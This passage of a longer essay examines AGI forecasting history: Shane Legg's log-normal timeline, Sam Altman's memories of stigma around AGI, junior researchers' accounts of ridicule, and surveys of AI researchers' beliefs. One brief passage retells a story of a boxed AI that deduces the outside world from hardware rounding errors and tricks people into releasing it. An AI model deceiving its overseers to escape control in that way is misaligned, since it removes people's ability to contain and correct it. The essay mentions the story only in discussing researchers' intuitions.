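Much of this came true. The last step was the most speculative, because the argument doesn't show that a lifetime's worth of data is the amount that matters, or how long AGI would take once models had it. In 2009 Legg acknowledged that much remained unknown. He thought computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. He expected the hardest part to be understanding the brain's cortex, and found it difficult to say how much real progress neuroscientists were making on it. He guessed that machine learning would supply a substitute within ten years.

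By then he had been predicting "roughly human level AGI" in 2025 for about a decade. In the 2009 post he tried to be more precise, giving 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average, with a 90% chance that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036. On 31 December 2011 he wrote that he was leaving the prediction unchanged. He described it as a log-normal distribution and assumed nothing crazy would happen, such as a nuclear war.

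A log-normal distribution suits a waiting time. A wait can't be shorter than zero but can be very long, so the curve climbs fairly quickly to a peak and then falls away slowly through a long tail of late dates. The name comes from the fact that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. Two numbers fix its shape: μ, the center of the bell curve, and σ, which measures its width. With e standing for the constant 2.718, they give three different "middles":

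- The mode, the single most likely wait, is e^(μ − σ²).
- The median wait is e^μ.
- The mean, the average wait weighted by probability, is e^(μ + σ²/2).

The long tail makes the mean later than the median, and the median later than the mode. Counting from 2011, Legg's mode of 2025 is 14 years away and his mean of 2028 is 17 years away. Dividing the mean by the mode cancels μ and leaves 17/14 = e^(3σ²/2). Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives 0.194 = 3σ²/2, so σ² is 0.129 and σ is about 0.36. The median is the mode multiplied by e^(σ²), which gives 14 × 1.138, or 15.9 years, and puts Legg's median near 2027.

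Legg has since summarized his old forecast as a 50% chance by 2028. On his 2011 curve the chance by 2028 is actually 57%, because 2028 was the mean rather than the median. The curve differs a lot from another forecast he gave the same year. In an interview on the website LessWrong, he named the years by which he gave human-level machine intelligence a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. TIME quotes his 50% answer, 2028.

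| Arrival by | Interview, 2011 | Log-normal curve, December 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10% | 1% |
| 2028 | 50% | 57% |
| 2050 | 90% | 99% |

Legg's two forecasts nearly agree about 2028 but differ widely in how they spread the probability around it. In the interview he gave a 10% chance that AGI would arrive after 2050, while on his log-normal curve that chance is less than 1%. He may have picked the curve because it had roughly the right shape, without working out the tails. Shulman's complaint about overconfidence applies much more to the curve than to the interview. People who dismissed the interview forecast after hearing only "2028" missed that its 10% and 90% dates were thirty-two years apart.

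Legg also made a shorter-term prediction in the 2011 post. Within eight years he expected an impressive "proto-AGI", a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. At the end of 2019 separate programs could do each of these things to some extent, but nobody had combined them in one system. DeepMind's Gato, a single model that could handle images, video games and actions, came fairly close in 2022.

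### "Minimal AGI"

In December 2025 Legg returned to Google DeepMind's podcast for *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). The host, Hannah Fry, asked whether he still gave AGI a 50-50 chance by 2028. He said yes, and that listeners could see the prediction on his blog from 2009.

Legg's forecast is for what he calls "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive tasks that people can typically do. He chose this level because a machine below it would fail at things we would expect of an ordinary person, while a much higher bar would exclude many people. He proposes a test in two stages. First, the machine attempts a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which typical human performance is known. If it falls short of that performance on any task, it isn't AGI. If it passes, a team gets a month or two to look for a cognitive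 task that people can typically do and the machine cannot, and the team may examine the machine's inner workings. If they find none, Legg would say that minimal AGI has arrived for most practical purposes.

"Full AGI" would cover the whole range of human cognition, including inventing new physical theories and composing great symphonies. He expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. Superintelligence lies beyond full AGI, and he has tried several times to define it but is not happy with any of his definitions.

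In December 2025, Legg did not think any system had reached even the minimal level. AI was already far better than people at some things, such as speaking 150 languages, but it was poor at learning new skills over a long period, as an employee does in a new job. It was also unreliable at reasoning about pictures. It might mistake a distant car for a small one, or miscount the lines leading out of a point in a diagram.

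Fry praised Legg for his consistency, and his dates have moved very little over two decades. (In 2022 he had put the 50-50 point at "around 2030-ish".) But a forecaster who repeats the same date as it gets closer is changing the forecast. The 2011 curve put 36% of the probability before the end of 2025. By Legg's own account AGI had not arrived, which left 64 percentage points. Of these, 21 fall between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028, and 21 divided by 64 is 33%. Sticking to the curve would have meant giving AGI a one-in-three chance by 2028 and moving the median to about 2030. Legg said one in two, so either he had become more optimistic about the pace of progress or he was predicting something easier than he had in 2011.

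Probably both are true to some extent. "Roughly human level" in 2009 was vague enough to include much of what Legg now reserves for full AGI. Minimal AGI is a lower bar than HLMI, which also covers physical work, but it is still demanding, because a machine that fails even one of thousands of typical tasks does not qualify. Legg told Fry that when he asks people why they expect AGI in three years or in twenty, he often finds that they are using a different definition, and that in some cases he agrees with them about what will happen. Counting those people as believers and skeptics would therefore exaggerate the split in the field.

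Legg has joked about how people will judge his forecasts. In 2009 he predicted that when AGI arrived, skeptics would deny it. In 2023 he told Patel he was sure that in 2029 someone would say "Shane, you were wrong", and that he would have to remind them he had only said 50%. He's right that one outcome can't refute a 50% forecast, but for the same reason AGI arriving in 2028 would do little to vindicate it.

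### Altman's account of 2014

Altman describes a harsher penalty than rolled eyes. In January 2025 he told Bloomberg that pursuing AGI was "cancelable" before OpenAI. Dyos (2025), in *Sam Altman says he 'stalked' his OpenAI cofounder to convince him*, retells the interview for Fortune and explains that the word meant it could ruin a career. Altman recalled that in 2014 "people were afraid to talk to me" because he was telling them he wanted to start an AGI effort. In the video interview *How to Build the Future*, he said that at the time "you weren't allowed to say that" in the field.

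Altman's short 2014 blog post *AI*, about a trend he thought people were probably ignoring, gives some support to this. He wrote that artificial intelligence had failed to work for so long that it had a bad reputation, and that "CS professors mention it with a smirk." He thought most people were far too pessimistic, and that AGI might work and would be the biggest development in technology ever if it did.

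Smirking at someone is milder than ending their career, though. Altman was describing professors' attitude to AI, and especially to neural networks, which had disappointed people before. He didn't mention anyone who was afraid to discuss the subject. He partly shared the professors' doubts, writing in the same post that AI "likely won't work", as one could say of any new technology.

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman published two blog posts about superhuman machine intelligence. He called it probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and asked governments to regulate it. He thought many people were almost proud of believing that no machine would ever reproduce what went on in their heads, and he called it sloppy and dangerous to dismiss the threat as remote. He was complaining about complacency, and did not suggest that anyone was keeping quiet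 out of fear. At the end he thanked seven people by name for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who now runs Anthropic, so Amodei at least was willing to have his name attached to the subject.

Warning about such machines may have been safer than proposing to build one. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made the danger a topic for serious people in 2014, and Altman recommended the book in his post. An academic could read a draft about regulation without risking much, and still not want colleagues to know that he was thinking of joining an AGI laboratory. So the posts don't contradict Altman's memory of frightened researchers, but they don't support it either.

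They make clear that he was not predicting AGI soon. He wrote that it was very hard to know how close it was, that he found it difficult to have strong opinions about whether it was ten years away or a hundred, and that superhuman machine intelligence was probably still decades away. The taboo he remembers was against wanting to build AGI. Of the two founders, only Legg had published an early date for AGI.

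The chronology is also a small problem. According to a transcript by The Singju Post (2025), Altman told an audience of young entrepreneurs in June 2025 that the founders had spent 2015 discussing whether to start OpenAI, and that the decision had been close to a coin flip. If so, it is a little odd that people were already avoiding him in 2014 because he wanted to start an AGI effort. He may have raised the idea informally before the serious discussions began, or he may have misremembered the year after a decade.

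When OpenAI launched in December 2015, Elon Musk, another of its founders, told the New York Times that the aim was to develop AI in a way that "is safe and is beneficial to humanity", a remark repeated in Mind Matters (2021). It shows that the founders wanted the public to see OpenAI as a project about safety, but not what other researchers thought of it. In *How to Build the Future*, someone, apparently the interviewer, Garry Tan, recalls a "rash of criticism" of OpenAI at the time. Tan has Altman's old job at Y Combinator, so he was friendly to Altman, and he was recalling events from years before.

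Altman also likes to tell a story about an email Musk sent a few years later. The founders had shown Musk an early language model, GPT-1, and he replied, in Altman's retelling, that it was "crap" and that OpenAI had a 0% chance of success. Altman went home that night wondering whether Musk was right. The email was evidently painful, but it is not evidence that people were punished for wanting AGI, because Musk was a co-founder who had looked at the work and thought it was bad.

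Documents from the time support part of what the two men remember. In 2009 some researchers were leaving the word out of their papers because they feared looking like cranks, and in 2014 computer science professors were smirking at AI. The claim that talk of AGI could end a career rests on Altman's memory. He wasn't a researcher and had no academic career to lose, so he must be describing what other people feared, and he hasn't said who they were.

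Businesses were noticeably less shy about AGI. Google bought DeepMind, whose declared mission was to build AGI, in 2014, the same year in which Altman says people were afraid to talk to him. The one recruit he describes in detail wasn't put off for long either. People kept recommending Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to create AlexNet, a program that recognized objects in pictures much better than its predecessors. Altman says he "stalked" Sutskever at a conference and caught him in a hallway. They agreed to have dinner, and Sutskever became OpenAI's chief scientist. AlexNet had already made his reputation, so the association was less risky for him than for most.

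### Ridicule as a recruiting tool

Altman now presents the ridicule as one of OpenAI's main advantages. Asked how OpenAI had hired so many leading researchers, often with less money to offer than its competitors, he said in Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years* (2025) that the pitch was to come and build AGI. He said this was so "heretical" that it filtered out 99% of the world and left "the really talented, original thinkers". In June 2025 he told the entrepreneurs that 99% of people thought OpenAI was crazy, but that the other 1% included many smart people who didn't really have anywhere else to go.

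Researchers who wanted to work on AGI in 2015 did have somewhere else to go, since they could apply to DeepMind, which had Google's money behind it. Altman acknowledged this in the same conversation when he said that DeepMind had seemed "impossibly far ahead". He probably means that very few other employers were competing for these researchers, which is still an advantage.

This kind of filter also selects people for their willingness to join a project that others find absurd, which is only loosely connected to talent, and cranks pass it easily. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 researchers are outstanding, that 1% of the 10,000 would consider joining an AGI laboratory, and that outstanding researchers are three times as likely as the others to consider it. Of the 100 willing researchers, 25 would then be outstanding. A quarter of the laboratory's applicants would be outstanding, compared with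 a tenth of the field, but it would still have to interview carefully to screen out the other three-quarters.

The stigma in this example also deprives the laboratory of 975 of the 1,000 best people in the field. OpenAI began, Altman recalled, with eight people and then grew to twenty. A group that small could recruit well from 25 excellent candidates whom hardly anyone else was trying to hire. A company that needs hundreds of researchers would be much better off if the other 975 weren't embarrassed to apply. So the stigma could have helped OpenAI in its first years, even if it held back the field as a whole, but the benefit would have shrunk as the company grew.

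DeepMind fits the same pattern. Legg's interview question about AGI also filtered candidates, which was practical while the company was small. By 2023 he had started an internal community for employees interested in AGI, with around 600 members, about a quarter of the staff. Plenty of people who expect AGI wouldn't join such a group, but it seems unlikely that most of the staff had been hired for their enthusiasm about AGI.

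The stigma was plainly a handicap for DeepMind's work on AGI safety. Legg told Patel that it was always hard to hire people for this work, particularly in the early days. The first person to accept, in about 2013, would do it only part-time because he worried that giving up his research on making AI more capable would hurt his career. He had already published on AGI safety, so he was neither new to the subject nor embarrassed to be associated with it. This is the most concrete case in either founder's account, since it involves a specific person's choice, made for fear of the consequences. However, the choice was about a research topic, and he may have been right that there were few good jobs in AGI safety, whatever anyone thought of the people who worked on it.

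The people who had rolled their eyes at Legg seem to have lost very little. They had agreed with nearly everyone else, and when opinion changed they could apply to DeepMind, though Legg doesn't say whether any of them were hired. Scharfstein and Stein's model of herding predicts this, because being wrong does little harm to a person's reputation when most others were wrong too.

It is hard to say how much the ridicule helped either company hire. DeepMind had Google's money after 2014. OpenAI had famous founders, and once Sutskever joined, other researchers had a good reason to take it seriously. Altman's explanation is also a familiar kind of advice for entrepreneurs. He told the audience in June 2025 that a start-up doing the same thing as everyone else finds it very hard to attract talented people, while a company doing something unique has a tailwind. Founders who pursued an unpopular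 idea and failed are rarely invited to speak about it, so it is difficult to know how often mockery helps.

If early OpenAI did benefit from having few rivals, it had lost that benefit by 2022, and Altman was thinking about how to discourage new ones. He sent OpenAI's board an email on October 1, 2022 that became public through the 2026 trial in Musk v. Altman. The programmer Simon Willison, who quotes the email on his blog, says Altman wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before OpenAI's competitor Stability did. One reason Altman gave was that such releases make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

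## Junior researchers' accounts of AGI talk as a career risk, 2010–2022

Graduate students and other junior researchers had more to lose than Legg or Altman by talking about AGI. They depended on supervisors for references, on reviewers for publications and on committees for jobs. Few wrote about this at the time. Most accounts date from 2022 or later and come mainly from people who now work on AI risk. People who once expected AGI soon, changed their minds and went on to ordinary careers in fields such as computer vision have little reason to write about the experience.

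### Krueger in Montreal

The fullest account is by David Krueger, who in 2026 published a memoir in several parts about more than twelve years of arguing over AI risk. As far as he knows, he was the second person ever to enter the field largely because he was worried about human extinction. In the summer of 2009, when he was an undergraduate doing neuroscience research in Houston, a professor gave a five-minute talk on deep learning and ended with the conventional wisdom that it didn't work. In late 2012 he watched Geoffrey Hinton's online course and learned that it did. His estimate of when human-level AI would arrive fell in an afternoon from at least a century to a couple of decades. (When Mattila interviewed him for *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* in 2026, he remembered the earlier estimate as "centuries". It's a small difference, but the conversations he reports are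 nearly as old.)

Krueger began a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013, when it was one of the best places in the world to study deep learning. He expected the experts to have good reasons not to worry about extinction, to be looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or not to have thought about it. He met a few who welcomed the prospect, but most hadn't thought about it.

Krueger kept quiet at first because he wasn't sure how people would react. In the first conversation he remembers, over drinks, a labmate asked what everyone thought would happen once AI became superhuman. Krueger said it would "eat the earth", and that what came after was hard to predict. He tried to explain that such a system would probably want to colonize the reachable universe, and would find better uses for the planet's matter. Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy, and he thinks they still thought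 so at the end, though he doesn't remember the conversation very well.

The labmate had raised the subject, with a question that assumed superhuman AI would arrive. Krueger gave no date, and it was his view of what the machines would do that startled the others at the table. So the story is decent evidence that talk of AI destroying the planet sounded mad to deep-learning students in about 2013, but very little evidence of how they would have received a forecast that human-level AI was near.

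### An argument with a supervisor

After Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, newspapers spread simplified versions of its arguments. Krueger recalls that virtually all AI researchers were annoyed, and he believes they discussed the subject only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public. Yoshua Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, said people were worried because they read too much science fiction. Bengio played down the danger on Radio Canada and posted the interview to the research group's mailing list, along with an article criticizing an open letter on AI from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies.

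Krueger answered on the list that he agreed "more with the alarmists (although certainly not entirely)". He called for research to refocus radically on the risks, and said that political change was an even bigger priority. The discussion ran to 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger writes that from then on he was irrevocably "out of the closet" as what people would later call a doomer.

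Krueger reprints his email to the list in full, which makes it the best document in his account. It is more cheerful than the rest of the memoir. He wrote that the study of risks from very advanced AI was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field", and that he was happy to discuss it with anyone. He may have been talking the subject up to win people over, but a student who feared for his place would hardly have sent 21 messages contradicting his supervisor in front of the whole group.

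Bengio's replies read as disagreement. Krueger thought some of the arguments were poor, such as the point that whales have bigger brains than people and aren't superintelligent. But Bengio replied eleven times, which is a lot of attention for a famous professor to give a master's student, and by Krueger's account Bengio never advised him to drop the subject.

Krueger's peers seem to have been harsher. He says virtually everyone he talked to about the danger in those years mocked him, or called him crazy or a fearmonger. He doesn't quote any of these remarks at length or name anyone who made them.

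By 2016 the mood had improved. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a widely read paper, and the first workshop on AI safety at a top machine-learning conference had given the subject some legitimacy. Bengio had come to think that a few people should probably be thinking about the problem, although others were more pressing. Andrew Ng, another prominent deep-learning researcher, had compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. When Krueger told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and tell him about their own work on computer vision. He felt they were treating him like a member of a cult and politely avoiding hearing about his beliefs. They may also have been bored, and he says he still doesn't really know why they reacted that way.

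Seniority offered only partial protection. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the main AI textbook, began speaking publicly about the danger in 2013. His reputation kept his job safe, and Krueger hoped Russell's example would end the idea that no serious researcher was worried. But the deep-learning researchers around Krueger dismissed Russell as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", the methods that machine learning had displaced.

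Krueger's own career went well. He took his doctorate at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, and by January 2023 he was an assistant professor at Cambridge with seven doctoral students, according to *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, a set of interview highlights from that month. Later that year he initiated a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which the heads of the leading AI companies signed. Bengio now strongly advocates addressing the same risk. Krueger might have risen faster if he had kept quiet, and students who fared worse are less likely to give interviews. But his case shows that a student could argue throughout the 2010s that AI posed an extinction risk, even when his own supervisor disagreed, and still get a post at a leading university.

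In the 2023 interview, Krueger was also fairly generous to the colleagues who had dismissed him. He thought that machine-learning researchers and people working on existential safety each failed to appreciate the other's perspective. He described a kind of LessWrong story in which an AI that may answer only one yes-or-no question a day notices rounding errors in its hardware, works out from them what the outside world is like, and tricks everyone into letting it escape. Krueger didn't share the intuition behind such stories and wanted researchers to test it. A colleague who first encountered AI risk through a story like this had a reason to doubt it besides its being unfashionable.

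### Twenty percent on scaling

Another researcher, who later moved into AI safety, recalls that in 2016 they gave about a 20% chance to what became known as the scaling hypothesis. This is the idea that developers could reach AGI by training larger deep-learning systems with more computing power, without major new algorithms. The researcher's median forecast for AGI was still later than 2035. There seemed to be "a lot of social pressure from academic peers" against giving scaling even 20%, and against taking AGI or its safety seriously at all. The researcher believes this pressure made it harder to feel what the 20% implied, in particular that AGI might come very soon, and helped delay their move into full-time safety work.

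The two beliefs can be consistent, contrary to the objection that prompted the recollection. Even if AGI were certain to arrive by 2035 should the scaling hypothesis be true, that would contribute only 20 percentage points to the overall chance of AGI by then. For the median to fall in 2035, the remaining 80% of cases would have to contribute another 30 points, which means a 37.5% chance of AGI by 2035 even if scaling alone was not enough. Anyone who thought that chance was lower would have had a median after 2035. This researcher also expected scaling to require far more computing power than anyone had, and thought that building it up would probably take decades.

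So the late median doesn't need a social explanation. The researcher also cited the expected shortage of computing power and a failure to think hard enough about how the beliefs fitted together, and qualified the role of social pressure with "probably at least partly". The researcher doesn't say who the peers were or how long the delay lasted.

Even with these qualifications, the account is unusual because it describes pressure affecting a person's own thinking. Krueger always believed he was right, whereas this researcher held an opinion but somehow failed to take it seriously. An anonymous survey in 2016 would have recorded the 20% correctly but would not have detected this effect.

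Another participant in the same discussion did not seriously consider that AGI might arrive within a lifetime until about 2018, and now calls this an error. The participant says that academics almost universally ridiculed or ignored the possibility, but admits to having had little contact with the AI field at the time. The participant also argues that for each early forecaster who turned out to be extraordinarily right, like Legg, dozens were wrong, so an observer without hindsight would have been justified in giving Legg's dates only a little credence.

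### Bensinger on the slow spread of AGI talk

In 2022 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute started an exchange about why conversations about AGI were spreading so slowly in machine learning. It grew out of a Twitter argument about whether the people trying to build AGI understood the risks. Michael Page thought nobody had laid out the case for the risks very clearly. Oliver Habryka suspected that better arguments would do little good, because it is hard to convince people that their jobs are harmful.

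Bensinger disagreed with Page and thought Habryka's point was a small part of the explanation. He said a huge number of introductions to the subject already existed, and researchers could have talked about AGI far more than they did without coming close to having to quit. He thought the problem was that researchers who changed their minds about AGI usually didn't tell their colleagues, because they didn't want to sound like weird outsiders and worried that others would take it as an attack on the field. The idea of holding back research because of its distant consequences was also foreign to most scientists, and those who found it natural often felt nervous and alone when they talked about it.

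Bensinger argued that the field was in a state of pluralistic ignorance, with many people keeping similar thoughts to themselves, and that speaking bluntly would end it. He contrasted Stephen Hawking's careful public warning of 2014 with Elon Musk's offhand remark the same year that people working on AI were "summoning the demon". He thought Hawking seemed to be trying hard to appear sober, which led readers to think they had to watch their words on the subject, while Musk sounded unembarrassed. Bensinger said journalists tried to treat Musk's remark as a gaffe but found that people weren't backing them up.

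Bensinger also listed the ways researchers avoided the subject. Some changed the topic to whether "AGI" was the right word. Others said that AI would have huge effects "someday", or that scientists shouldn't speculate about the future at all. He noted that those who took this last position considered it irresponsible even to argue that AGI was more than a hundred years away.

This observation complicates his complaint, because a field that discourages all predictions of when AGI will arrive is not singling out the early ones. But a rule against speculation still burdens people with short timelines more, since they have more reason to speak than someone who thinks AGI is a century away.

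People who replied to Bensinger gave other explanations. One, who had experience at a big technology company, said that machine-learning staff there were too absorbed in everyday technical problems to think for themselves about the further future, and had no incentive to. Some found it so hard to get a model to do anything useful that they couldn't imagine one improving itself. Another respondent quoted the view that the AI winters had made AGI disreputable, much as a long history of overpromising had discredited nuclear fusion. On this view, mentioning AGI had become somewhat more acceptable in industry than in universities, which fits Legg's and Altman's experience of finding investors and buyers more easily than academic approval.

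Bensinger named no researcher who had kept quiet. He was an informed observer of machine learning, not a junior researcher in the field. He also worked for an organization that had tried for years to interest machine learning researchers in AGI risk, so it was natural for him to suspect that many of them privately agreed.

### What the silence and the speech cost

None of these people reports losing a job, grant or publication because they talked about AGI. The table sorts what they do report and includes the DeepMind recruit Legg described.

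| Reported cost | Who bore it | Subject | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridicule | Krueger, until about 2016 | Extinction risk | His memory |
| Polite lack of interest | Krueger, from about 2016 | Extinction risk | His memory |
| Open opposition from a supervisor | Krueger | Extinction risk | His email from the time, and his count of the replies |
| Delayed move into safety work | The researcher who gave scaling 20% | Scaling, AGI and its safety | Hedged memory |
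| Damage to a research career | DeepMind's first safety recruit, about 2013 | Safety research | Feared, and reported by Legg |
| Looking like an outsider | Unnamed machine-learning researchers | AGI in general | Bensinger's inference |
| Hostile reviews, lost grants, refused jobs | Nobody in these accounts | | None |

The empty last row doesn't prove much. Hiring committees rarely tell candidates why they chose somebody else, and a reviewer who thinks AGI is nonsense can always find another fault in the paper. But researchers have had years to come forward, and since 2023 a story of having been punished for foresight would reflect well on the person telling it. It is therefore mildly surprising that such stories contain so few specifics.

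Nearly all the hostility in the table was about danger. Dates came up mainly as a reason not to worry, as in Ng's comparison with Mars, and Krueger recalls that people basically thought human-level AI was too far off for its risks to matter. A student who said that extinction deserved attention therefore seemed to be saying that AGI was close. But it was possible to believe the first without the second. Altman warned of the danger in 2015, though he did not expect superhuman AI soon. A student who shared Krueger's dates but thought the results would be wonderful might have had a much easier time in Montreal. These accounts don't include anyone like that, so they can't show how much of the ridicule an early date alone would have attracted.

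### Fear or indifference

Colleagues who say nothing about AGI may be afraid to speak, or they may not care. Krueger's testimony mostly supports the second explanation. He told Mattila that he had hoped the leading experts would explain why he shouldn't be worried, but found that "nobody in the field was really thinking about this stuff".

Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers individually in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences, and 53 of the 97 were students or postdoctoral researchers. After briefly describing recent progress, Gates asked whether and when AI would become general enough to replace all current human jobs, including those of scientists and chief executives. At some point in the conversation, 73 said that it would happen, and 23 of those gave a date within fifty years. Thirty said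 at some point that it would never happen, but nine of them also estimated when it might.

Gates had the impression that people who hadn't thought about the question before were more likely to revise their estimates as they talked. When Gates followed up five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This looks more like people considering a question for the first time than researchers hiding a long-held view, which a single conversation would probably not change.

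Gates also asked some of them whether they would consider working on AI alignment, which means getting advanced systems to do what their designers intend. Those who were not interested commonly said that they had other priorities, needed to see examples of the problem in current systems, or weren't at the forefront of the relevant research. Fear of what colleagues would think was not a common answer. However, Gates was less likely to ask skeptics this question, and people may not volunteer that they are afraid of looking foolish. The analysis was also rough, because one person categorized most of the answers without a systematic check.

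Other researchers had considered the warnings and thought they were wrong. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini recalls a dinner in San Francisco where OpenAI brought together people from universities and industry to discuss GPT-2, its 2019 language model. He went as Google's representative to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. He now thinks that he was right about GPT-2 for the wrong reasons, that the model did no damage because it was not capable enough to do any, and that the people who said tools like it could cause harm in the future were correct. In 2019, he disagreed with the warnings openly, rather than ignoring them or keeping quiet to protect himself.

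An informal survey by the AI researcher Leo Gao offers evidence of indifference. In late 2024, he told friends that half the people at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, wouldn't know what AGI was. In *My hobby* (2026), he describes stopping people in the halls there and asking them what the letters stood for. Of 38 people, 24 (63%) could tell him. Several of the others guessed "artificial generative intelligence", and one guessed "Amazon general intelligence". Even if these people were a random sample of attendees, there were so few that the true figure could have been anywhere from about 47% to 77%.

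One skeptic suggested that nearly all AI researchers had heard of AGI and that many associated it with hype, so they might have brushed the question off. Gao had anticipated part of this objection by asking what the abbreviation stood for and avoiding the more contentious question of what it meant. He excluded two people who said they knew but walked away before answering. Those who said no seemed genuinely confused to him. He also doubted that language explained the result, because researchers from other countries generally use the English technical terms.

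Gao repeated the exercise with 115 people at the 2025 conference. The Atlantic reported in December 2025 that more than a quarter of the 115 people in an informal survey there could not say what AGI stood for. The matching totals suggest that this was Gao's survey, so the two reports probably aren't separate evidence. The magazine also reported that only 2 of the conference's 5,630 papers had AGI in the title.

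Perhaps a third of the people at NeurIPS in 2024 didn't recognize the abbreviation "AGI," so they were unlikely to be withholding forecasts about it out of fear. It is less clear how far this applies to the years when Krueger was a student. The conference was much smaller and more specialized then, which should have made the term more familiar, but newspapers had hardly begun to use it.

The count of titles is weaker evidence. Most papers are named after a method or a task, and researchers had little reason to put AGI in a title even in 2025, when the heads of the largest AI companies were discussing it in public. A list of titles would look much the same whether the authors were frightened, like the AGI researchers Legg knew in 2009, or working on something else.

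Researchers at these conferences now seem willing to discuss the wider subject. In 2025, Gao asked 21 people at ICLR, another AI conference, for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. The median answer was 10%.

Fear and indifference can occur in the same field. If fear kept researchers in the 1990s and 2000s from mentioning AGI, students who arrived later may have had no opinion to hide. Krueger's labmates in Montreal would fit this description. They thought his answer was crazy, but he remembers that they also seemed surprised he had an opinion at all.

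## What anonymous surveys of researchers show

Anonymous surveys should reveal whether many AI researchers expected human-level AI soon but kept quiet for fear of ridicule. Since 2016, several groups have asked researchers when they expect it, and one survey, in 2022, also asked them to guess what their colleagues thought. The results give little sign of a large hidden group with short timelines. The surveys could have missed a small group, and they began too late to test what Legg reported in 2009.

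### Language researchers on AGI in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language and from which large language models came. Respondents read a list of disputed statements, said whether they agreed with each one, and then guessed what share of their colleagues would. The organizers worried, among other things, that a young researcher might avoid an important topic, believing that the community didn't value it and reviewers would reject the work.

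In May and June 2022, 480 people completed the survey. Its target group was people who had written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the previous three years. About 6,300 people met that standard, and 327 of them, or 5%, completed the survey.

Among respondents who took a side, 58% agreed that understanding the possible development of AGI, and its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers. 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step toward AGI. On both questions, respondents' guesses of how many would agree were close to the true figures.

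This is evidence against pluralistic ignorance about AGI in NLP by 2022. If half of the 58% had kept their opinion to themselves while everyone else spoke freely, then for every 100 researchers, 71 would have spoken and 29 of those would have expressed that opinion. Colleagues could then reasonably have guessed that 41% held it.

The guesses about AGI may have been right partly by luck. Respondents chose one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and people with no idea may have chosen the middle one, a possibility that Michael and colleagues raise. On AGI, the middle happened to be correct. But respondents didn't choose the middle for everything. About half of them thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary to solve some important problems in the field, and about half said the same of built-in assumptions designed by experts. On both questions the average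 guess was at least 12 percentage points too low. Respondents were evidently willing to guess low when they thought a view was out of fashion, and they did not do so for AGI. If any NLP researchers were hiding their views in 2022, they were probably the ones who thought linguistic structure was necessary.

The survey reveals little about timelines, however. Michael and colleagues deliberately left AGI undefined, telling respondents to use the term as they thought the community should, and did not ask for a date. Someone could agree with both statements and still expect AGI to take a hundred years. By 2022, researchers had also been discussing GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, for two years, so a similar survey in 2012 might have had very different results.

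Another weakness is that respondents chose to take part. A random sample of 327 would be accurate to within about five percentage points, but a self-selected one may not be. Americans made up 58% of respondents, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. People who follow arguments about AGI on Twitter probably know their colleagues' views better than those who don't, so the field as a whole might have guessed those views less accurately.

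### The popularity of scaling

The respondents' largest error was overestimating support for scaling. They were asked whether existing techniques, scaled up with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. On average, they guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree, but only 17% did.

The statement is closely related to the scaling hypothesis, though the latter is about AGI. The researcher who gave the scaling hypothesis a 20% chance in 2016 felt pressure from academic peers not to go even that high. Six years later, NLP researchers thought nearly half their colleagues strongly believed in scaling.

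People who believed in scaling may have been more vocal than those who doubted it. In a group of 100 with 17 believers, the believers would make up 47% of the voices if all 17 spoke and only 19 of the 83 doubters did. Michael and colleagues suspect that popular discussion of the latest large models did not reflect opinion in the field. The guesses also varied a lot, so some of the error may come from unsure respondents choosing the middle range. Under either explanation, there would be no large group of researchers who secretly believed in scaling.

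Respondents also underestimated how critical their colleagues were. While 72% thought the field focused too much on scale, the average guess was 58%. Two-thirds thought most NLP research had dubious scientific value, 19 points more than respondents had guessed. Michael and colleagues suggest that people who hold this last opinion may be less likely to voice it in public. If so, some NLP researchers were censoring themselves in 2022, but they were critics of the field's work.

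Individual believers in scaling may still have had a hard time. They were a small minority, but their colleagues thought there were many more of them and mostly felt that scaling already got too much attention. A student who announced a belief in scaling might have met resentment rather than ridicule.

### Dates for high-level machine intelligence

The main evidence about timelines comes from AI Impacts, Katja Grace's group, which surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with one from 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar survey from 2019.

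| Survey | Responses | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all jobs are automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Somewhat above 15% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2019 | 524, of which 296 usable | 20% | 2060 | — |
| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

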